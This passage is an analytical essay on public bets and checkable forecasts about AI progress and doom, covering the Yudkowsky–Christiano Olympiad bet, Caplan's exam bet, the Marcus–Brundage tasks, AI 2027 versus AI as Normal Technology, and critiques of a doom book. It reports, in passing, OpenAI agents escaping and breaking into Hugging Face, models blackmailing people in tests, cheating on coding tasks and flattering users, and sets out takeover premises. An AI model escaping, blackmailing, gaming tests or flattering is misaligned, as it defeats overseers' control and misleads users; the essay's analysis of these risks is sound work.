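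All three bets are still open. If the pessimists win, there will be no one to congratulate them.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano staked their reputations rather than money. Both fear AI, but Christiano expected smoother progress. In late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found this surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Those developments might take decades. Yudkowsky could also win a bet against such fast growth only once the end of the world looked too close for a four-year doubling to happen first.

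Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad as the subject of their bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano offered him a chance to revise this, then treated it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

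Yudkowsky and Christiano had worded their predictions differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability to win gold by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. Christiano explained the difference on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page for people who wanted to bet along, and hoped that he and Yudkowsky could resolve it. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result in July 2025, one reader thought it didn't quite meet the standard yet. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

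The usual measure of how much such a result should count is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability one person gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. Here it is 16% ÷ 8%, or two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of their trust and Christiano one third. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, an eighth of a bit.

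Two to one is weak evidence. Both men had expected AI to fail, Yudkowsky less confidently. Reaching odds of more than a hundred to one would take seven independent results of this strength, all going the same way. One reader thought even a factor of two was far too generous and preferred something like 1.05. Christiano agreed that nobody had to use his figure, since the result compared a few hours of thought by each man rather than two whole theories of AI. Another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. If so, much of the credit belongs to people who don't share Yudkowsky's fears.

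The same calculation shows how strongly survival would support the sceptic. Colbourn put the chance of extinction by January 2028 at a little under 50%, and Grilo put it at practically nothing. If people are still alive then, the ratio will be about 100% ÷ 50%, again roughly two to one, but in the sceptic's favour. Grilo winning the €20,000 would therefore be about as strong evidence against Colbourn as the Olympiad result was against Christiano. It would be weaker evidence against somebody who had put the risk by that date at 10%, because that person would have given survival a 90% chance, making the ratio only about 1.1 to one.

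Christiano wrote down how his other beliefs would change if an AI won a gold medal, which is more useful than a probability alone. A win might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. The chance of a hard takeoff might rise because a win would suggest that progress depended on engineering effort rather than on gradual increases in model size. He thought a win would also be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would mean that his own error bars were too narrow.

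These figures also imply how far his estimate should have fallen if AI had failed. If he saw an 8% chance of it rising from 25% to 40%, then in the other 92% of cases it had to fall to about 23.7% for the average to stay at 25%. Four years of failure would hardly have reassured him, and he never claimed otherwise.

Christiano had also said he would update in the same direction, but by somewhat less, if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. The 2025 systems won gold but missed one problem, which was the hardest under his rule. By his own terms, he should have moved towards 40% and 50% without reaching them. He gave public warnings about AI in November 2026, but that was after another sixteen months of progress, so nobody can tell how much of his concern comes from the Olympiad.

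Yudkowsky gave a probability of 16% but no matching list of how he would update his views. When the result came in, one reader commented that they had lost track of the two men's underlying disagreement. Christiano had warned at the start that the contest would provide little evidence about the deepest parts of it. Companies had put little effort into theorem proving before 2022, so a sudden success there wasn't good evidence about whether progress would be sudden in fields where many companies already compete.

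### An economist's exams

Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, began with ChatGPT getting a D on Caplan's latest midterm exam in labour economics. In January 2023, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver far too little, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. He will mark its answers as if a student had written them. If the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his stake at once.

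Caplan is therefore both a bettor and the examiner, which would worry most opponents. Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another economist, who has the power to replace an exam with an older one.

Caplan's bet went wrong after three months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, and wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He first suspected that the training data included his earlier post, which contained the answers, though friends assured him it didn't. To check, he tried a midterm from a new course that had no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, higher than every student. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan called it "the real deal" and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

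Caplan's marking is open to criticism. On a question about universal basic income, he took off five of the fifteen points, partly because GPT-4 hadn't said that the real point of an experiment would be to convince believers that the policy was misguided. A reader objected that this penalised a student for having different politics. But harsh marking helped Caplan's side of the bet, and GPT-4 still got an A. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the original exam himself, trying to be as fussy as Caplan, and reached the same grade. He didn't think the margin was large enough to be sure of five As out of six.

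Before GPT-4, Caplan had expected AI to be getting an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more is 7 in 64, or 11%, which would have given Caplan an 89% chance of winning. After the first A, he put his chance at 10% to 15%, and thought he could win only by luck. One exam had cut his odds by a factor of more than 40, compared with a factor of two from the Olympiad. GPT-4's grade was strong evidence because Caplan had predicted fairly precisely, and wrongly, that AI would get a C that year and a B three years later.

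He still refused to concede, partly because of luck and partly because inflation kept reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. The formal test is due by January 2029. By February 2025, bettors on the prediction site Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to a list of related markets on the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. In that other bet, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had taken the sceptical side, arguing that AI would progress more slowly than others expected. Bettors gave them a 2% chance of winning by 2030.

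None of this changed Caplan's view of the danger. He made the new bet with Colbourn three years after GPT-4's exams, and summed up his view of human extinction by AI as "Bah!" He also doubts that AI will transform the economy soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if AI drastically changes the economy, for good or ill, by the end of 2044. Caplan will decide whether this has plausibly happened.

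His view of the danger is consistent, since an economics exam is evidence only about the first step in the case for catastrophe. But he expected AI to fail the exams because of a general rule about overhyped technology, and he now calls AI the exception to that rule. It is odd for him to keep predicting AI's economic effects from those of earlier technologies without explaining why AI should be an exception on exams but not in the economy.

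### Gary Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, has repeatedly challenged the optimists to bet. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered him a wager on five tasks. They included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk didn't reply, though Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake and others raised the pool to $500,000 within hours.

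Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it. He reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor soon proposed raising the stakes to $10 million. Musk's date has passed, and Marcus would have had a strong claim to the money.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. They published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

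At those odds Brundage should want to be at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. But the odds are weaker evidence of what the two men believe because, according to a footnote, both will donate their stakes whatever happens, and the bet decides only who picks the charity. They also asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and he didn't publish a probability, so no likelihood ratio between the two men can be calculated. Outsiders were less confident than Brundage that he would win. In early 2025, Metaculus' forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. It also gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had earlier proposed to Musk would happen before 2030, so forecasters expected him to lose that test but win the harder one he agreed with Brundage.

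A panel acceptable to both sides will judge the bet and may take months to decide. A task counts if the panel thinks it was feasible by the deadline with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has performed it. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, wouldn't count.

At the turn of 2026, Marcus judged that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. That count is now out of date. The panel hasn't ruled on anything, but this is roughly how the tasks stand against what AI can do in December 2026:

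| Task | State | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Arguable | How to test a sense of humour |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably done | Whether it is reliable enough |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Probably done | Whether any facts are invented |
| Master almost any new video game in hours | Arguable | How many games "almost any" covers |
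| Write persuasive legal briefs | Probably done | Whether every cited case exists |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable | What "bug-free" means at that length |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown | Literary merit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | Literary merit |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Arguable | Whether famous theorems count, and how much people helped |
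| Convert proofs into checkable form | Probably done | Whether it works on 20 papers out of 20 |

Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. If the judges don't think AI can write a prizewinning book or screenplay, he needs all the other tasks, including the four arguable ones. AI has most clearly exceeded 2024 expectations in mathematics, where it has proved some of the most famous conjectures and routinely writes proofs that a computer can check. One of the first readers to comment on the bet thought the terms favoured Marcus, because few humans could write a Pulitzer-calibre book either.

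Marcus and Brundage both said that AI completing eight tasks, which would lose Marcus the bet, would be strong evidence that it had become general. Marcus made no such commitment about danger, and his views on danger don't depend much on tests like these. He told the podcast *Doom Debates* that catastrophe seemed likely but that literal extinction was very improbable, because people are resourceful and live all over the world. He later raised his estimate of extinction. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he attributes the increase to power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference, which are faults of the people in charge of AI rather than measures of AI's capability.

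The list also leaves out the abilities that many sceptics would most want to see. Marcus and Brundage dropped every task that involves acting in the physical world, partly because progress in hardware is hard to predict and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A sceptic who thinks AI needs human workers in power stations and chip factories would therefore have no reason to change their mind even if AI completed all ten tasks.

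## The exchange between "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two groups published complete but incompatible accounts of AI's future, "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027". The groups have since put a good deal of work into finding evidence that would favour one account over the other.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with dated events. In it, AI agents start out in 2025 as clumsy assistants and take over programming at the leading company by early 2027. They then speed up the research that produces their successors, and by the end of that year there is superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at practically everything. The story has two endings, one in which the developers race on and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project,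 which produced the scenario. His co-authors include the blogger Scott Alexander.

The second account, *AI as Normal Technology*, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute twelve days later. In it, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because methods have to be invented, turned into products and then adopted by people and organisations, and each stage limits the speed of change. Their follow-up of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

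Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of most jobs, and they think people can keep control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea.

Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, including the speed limits and the idea that people can control an AI without first giving it the right aims. They replied that he had misidentified their cruxes. Alexander's main question is whether AI will improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this, because they think the limits on powerful AI lie mostly outside the system, where better design can't remove them. The two sides therefore had no double crux, since an answer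 that changed Alexander's mind might not change theirs.

The forecasts were also closer together than the titles suggest. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were later. A hypothetical forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, and still think the event will probably come after 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they saw as the median outcome and chose not to give probabilities.

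### What Narayanan said would move him

Also in April 2025, Narayanan discussed his view with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and later one of the investigators of OpenAI's escaped agents. Their conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, begins with an agent that books travel. To become reliable, it has to make mistakes with real bookings and learn from them. That takes time, and few customers want to risk their own holidays on it. Narayanan thinks much of AI's learning will have to happen this way, inside real organisations, so its speed will depend on the outside world.

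Cotra asked what would follow if training on games, code and simulations carried over to messy real tasks. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against him. During the conversation he accepted several other observations as reasons to change his mind:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- By 2026 there is a general personal assistant that sends emails and books flights well enough that he would want to use it.
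- Somebody develops a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- Inside AI companies, people let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.
- In cybersecurity, the balance shifts towards attackers as AI improves.

The last of these concerns danger more than speed, and it would convince him that there is some level of ability at which society should consider slowing AI development. He also said he could support some version of a pause if a trial showed that AI can guide school pupils through making smallpox, provided that the pause would keep attackers from getting that ability.

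This list is more useful than Etzioni's canaries because most of the items are things an AI company or a university could set out to demonstrate. But only one item has a date, and none has a number. Narayanan prefers this because he thinks questions with clear yes-or-no answers are too narrow. He would rather collect many indicators and use human judgement to decide which worldview they fit, but the people judging will usually have a worldview already.

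He also discounted in advance one of the signs that mattered most to the sceptics of 2023, a model's ability to escape and copy itself. He assumes that every model will be able to do this, and thinks safety shouldn't depend on its being difficult. So by his own account, the escape of OpenAI's agents was no reason to change his mind on that point.

Cotra asked most of the questions and offered no comparable list of her own. Her main objection was that she and Narayanan were thinking about different events. He was asking when AI would have spread through the whole economy, including the most cautious professions, while she was asking where the first disaster would happen, and people who want to do harm don't wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan drew the same distinction in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. Their case against a catastrophe through misuse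 depends on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do, and on governments paying for better defences, which they say governments have been reluctant to do. A sceptic therefore can't treat slow adoption in offices as evidence that an AI-assisted pandemic is unlikely.

### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, brought the other authors together and drafted a statement of what they agreed on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, lists eleven points of agreement.

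Six of the points concern policy. Both teams think nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably behave as people intend, that today's systems shouldn't control anything critical, and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous. The other five are about what will happen, and they depend on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. If companies develop and deploy it within ten years, both agree that things will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful.

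These are the main claims from both sides that somebody could check:

| Claim | Whose | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | AI 2027 | Mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | AI 2027 | 2025 | Slightly exceeded |
| AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence | AI 2027 | During 2027 | Open |
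| The world looks much as it did in 2025 | Normal Technology | 2027 | Open |
| AI can't clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events | Normal Technology | No date | Under pressure |
| AI can't clearly beat them at persuading people to act against their own interests | Normal Technology | No date | Open |
| People still outperform the best AI in many jobs | Normal Technology | 2075 | Open |
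| AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks | Both | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI can't discover new science independently | Both | Early 2029 | Failing |
| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Both | Early 2029 | Open, but one side has changed its mind |
| AI may still bungle a simple flight booking | Both | End of 2029 | Open |

AI systems' results on ForecastBench cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting, but don't refute it, because the claim was particularly about trained teams using simple software.

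The two teams have also made some of the same mistakes. Both expected that AI would still be incapable of independent discovery in early 2029, but it proved famous mathematical conjectures more than two years before then. Neither team hinted that it expected such proofs, though one could object that mathematics isn't science or that people chose the problems. Both also wrote that AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues reported "mounting evidence" in the newsletter that agents can do so on certain kinds of task.

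Evidence on the points where the two teams disagree will arrive late. When they published the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, while those of his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland were 2033 and 2035. A sceptic who waited to see whether strong AGI arrived would learn that the scenario was right at about the time its dangers began. Both teams recognised the problem and said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner. One reader asked which observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view, and none of the eleven points answers that.

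### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo's team had filled the scenario with numbers so that people could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, and put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on the programming test had been surprisingly slow, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October, whereas a company in the scenario reached it in June. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that AI assistants able to book a trip or order food would struggle to win users.

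The grade implies later dates for the scenario's final acceleration, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They scored their own predictions, but they didn't choose the most favourable method. Counting every prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, would have given 75% or 84%. One item shows how much a score can depend on the baseline. The length of programming task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shown readers, which contained an error.

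Between April and November 2025, before this grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. They attributed the later dates to events and to improvements in their model.

In 2026 the timelines began to shorten instead. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In July, new data raised the scenario's grade from 65% to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies rather than the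 length of tasks.

### The forecasts of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs that do research than have the best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

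Their most important evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. They used it to calculate that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then estimated the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also discarded every simulated future from their model that didn't match the 1.7 figure. Half of the remaining futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

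That last method deserves less weight than the others. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's basic structure may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that fit won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and said they were publishing quickly because the matter was urgent. The estimate behind the update is also uncertain. METR thought Anthropic's total speed-up was about twofold but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

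Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but points out that they concern only AI research. He argues that METR's report contains no evidence about the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because it may require data that can only come from the outside world.

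Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is a little more impressed. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck arguments he had seen from economists, though a shortage could still slow progress later. He updated a lot towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

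### The other side on the same day

Also on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. In medicine, for instance, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years and want to know how to make them faster.

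They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to put measuring it first on their research agenda. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI and explained why they seldom discussed it.

Kapoor and colleagues still hold that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast society changes, and they still want to spread defences across society instead of relying on well-behaved models. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. To test this, they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers from the first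 test.

### Did they keep to what they had said?

Kokotajlo's team mostly did. When progress ran slower than their scenario, they moved their dates later. They moved them earlier again because of their measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. That speed-up is central to their scenario, and they were already tracking it in February, when it was evidence against them.

They were less careful in comparing the new evidence with the old scenario. The full title of the November update says the intelligence explosion looks like it will happen in 2027 "after all", but "five months ahead" refers to one measure at one company. In July they still graded the scenario at about 75% overall. A year earlier, they had also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that partly automated research would accelerate progress, "but not dramatically so". They had allowed in a footnote that normality might end somewhat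 before strong AGI, which explains part of the difference. The rest is a change of mind, and readers can see how large that change is because the dates and percentages are published.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also show that they have been consistent. They wrote in 2025 that people shouldn't doubt their thesis more after a sudden breakthrough or believe it more after a disappointing model, so they have done what they said they would by holding firm through a year of fast progress. They also didn't invent the chasm afterwards, since Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that AI seemed to be getting more uneven, and better mainly where answers are clearly right or wrong. The risk is that any task AI masters can be reclassified as easily verified. Letting outside reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough is a sensible protection against that.

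It is harder to tell how much automated research has changed Narayanan and Kapoor's views. They had conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began improving itself, so stronger signs of self-improvement should have lowered their confidence somewhat. They gave no starting probability, so outsiders can't see whether it fell. Narayanan had also told Cotra that a view inside the companies, showing people handing broad responsibilities to AI, would be "really strong evidence". METR's report gives a partial view of that kind. It covered the speed of research rather than AI running teams or spending money, so he could fairly say that his condition hasn't been met, but the report came close enough to meeting it that he ought to say that explicitly.

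In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that the speed of development is therefore less of a worry. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal use as deployment, but the distinction would then be much less reassuring, because outsiders have few ways to intervene in what a company does with its own models.

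The end of 2027 will test the two views less than the November forecasts suggest. A superhuman AI researcher could be at work inside one company while hospitals, schools and most offices look much as they did in 2025, and both sides would have been right. The forecast that separates them is the 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Narayanan and Kapoor have already agreed that their view fails if such AI arrives and companies deploy it. If it doesn't arrive, that favours the view that it was practically impossible by a likelihood ratio of between 1.5 and 2.9 to one, about as much as the Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky. But if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down before the end of 2027, its absence will be little evidence for or against either view.

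## Whether forecasts of AI doom can be tested before the event

"AI 2027" dated its predictions, so readers could see when they ran late. The best-known book about the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date for its main claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published the book in September 2025. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

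The claim is that if anybody builds a superintelligence, humanity won't survive, so our survival doesn't count against it unless somebody has built one. Critics say that no other evidence could count against it.

### The argument in seven premises

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book has premises that "aren't fully explained". But S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, summarises it chapter by chapter for readers of the discussion site LessWrong, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, make much the same case for MIRI in a shorter text. The argument comes down to seven premises:

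| Premise | Testable on today's AI? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can far surpass human ability | Partly | Progress stalls near the level of the best people in field after field |
| 2. Developers don't understand how the AIs they train think | Yes | Researchers can reliably read a model's aims from its inner workings |
| 3. Very capable AI pursues goals persistently | Partly | Agents become more capable but still give up at obstacles |
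| 4. Training produces goals that differ from the intended ones | Yes | Models keep to the intended goals in situations unlike their training |
| 5. A superintelligence with such goals would leave no room for people | No | A superintelligence with unintended goals spares people |
| 6. It would defeat humanity | No | People contain a hostile superintelligence |
| 7. Safety methods have to work on it at the first try, and methods tested on weaker AI probably won't | Partly | The same methods keep working through large jumps in ability |

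The conclusion depends on all seven premises being true. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only about a 48% chance. To reach 93%, they would need to give every premise a 99% chance, including the ones about an AI that nobody has built.

Some of the premises are well supported. To show that AI doesn't stop at human level, Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but AI has also recently proved famous conjectures, which makes it hard to argue that it will stop at human level in mathematics. The dispute is mostly about what goals AIs have and whether people can correct them.

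### The charge from Mechanize

Two of the critics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, were mentioned earlier as bettors. With Ege Erdil they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares argue by parable. Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AI's goals will go wrong contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented company, but almost no research on real models. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the AI that comes before a hostile superintelligence, and say it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

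Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss AI's good behaviour as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that when an AI says it is friendly, this is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it to say so. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

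### Impossible to refute, or hard to test yet

A theory that is impossible to refute fits whatever happens. For example, no growth figure could ever contradict the claim that "the economy will grow unless something prevents it". Other theories do rule something out but can't be tested yet. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. For half a century no observation could have shown that he was wrong, and he died in 1742, before the comet returned as predicted.

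Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, like Halley's prediction, could be proved false. If somebody builds a superintelligence with today's methods and people are still alive and in good health long afterwards, the thesis is wrong. But running this test might kill everyone, and if the thesis is right, nobody will be left to record the result. "Unfalsifiable" is therefore too strong a word on its own, and the essay's claim depends on the qualifier "functionally". Barnett and colleagues have shown that the thesis as a whole can't be tested safely.

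A forecast of AI doom could still be true even if no catastrophe has happened so far. A frozen pond may hold nineteen skaters and then break when a twentieth steps on. The fact that it held nineteen is poor evidence that it will hold twenty, and it doesn't make an earlier warning nonsense. But whoever gives the warning can drill a hole and measure the ice. A claim about a threshold deserves belief to the extent that somebody has measured the things it depends on. In the book's case, these are the premises marked "yes" or "partly".

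Defenders of the book add that the opposite claim is no easier to test. If one person expects AI to become steadily more capable and then kill everyone, and another expects the same progress to end well, nothing that happens before then will show who is right. Critics reply that a theory that rules out some observations is still better than one that rules out none. That is true, but the claim that people will manage to correct a superintelligence also rules out little that could be observed before the event.

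This reply removes a reason for treating safety as the default, but it doesn't make doom more probable, and it should make both sides less confident. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post published on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, in which Yudkowsky called it "obvious at this point" that humanity wouldn't solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. That is too confident a claim for someone who can't test half of their premises.

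### What today's models can show

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from real systems, though most of it is in an online appendix. They list six kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say one would expect this behaviour if training gives AIs alien drives, but not if it were easy to make AIs nice.

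Barnett and colleagues reply that none of this behaviour is alien, because blackmail, cheating, antisemitism and flattery are human vices and the models learned from human writing. They add that such behaviour is rare. S.K. offers stranger examples, such as a version of ChatGPT that kept bringing up spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI would be very reassuring, given what ordinary Germans came to support under the Nazis.

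The argument over the word "alien" matters less than either side suggests. The book's premise is that training produces goals the developers didn't intend, and flattery is a clear example, even though people flatter each other too. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to flatter users, but training rewarded them for it anyway. Goals can be unintended without being deadly, though, and Barnett and colleagues are right that six examples of bad behaviour fall far short of showing that they are deadly.

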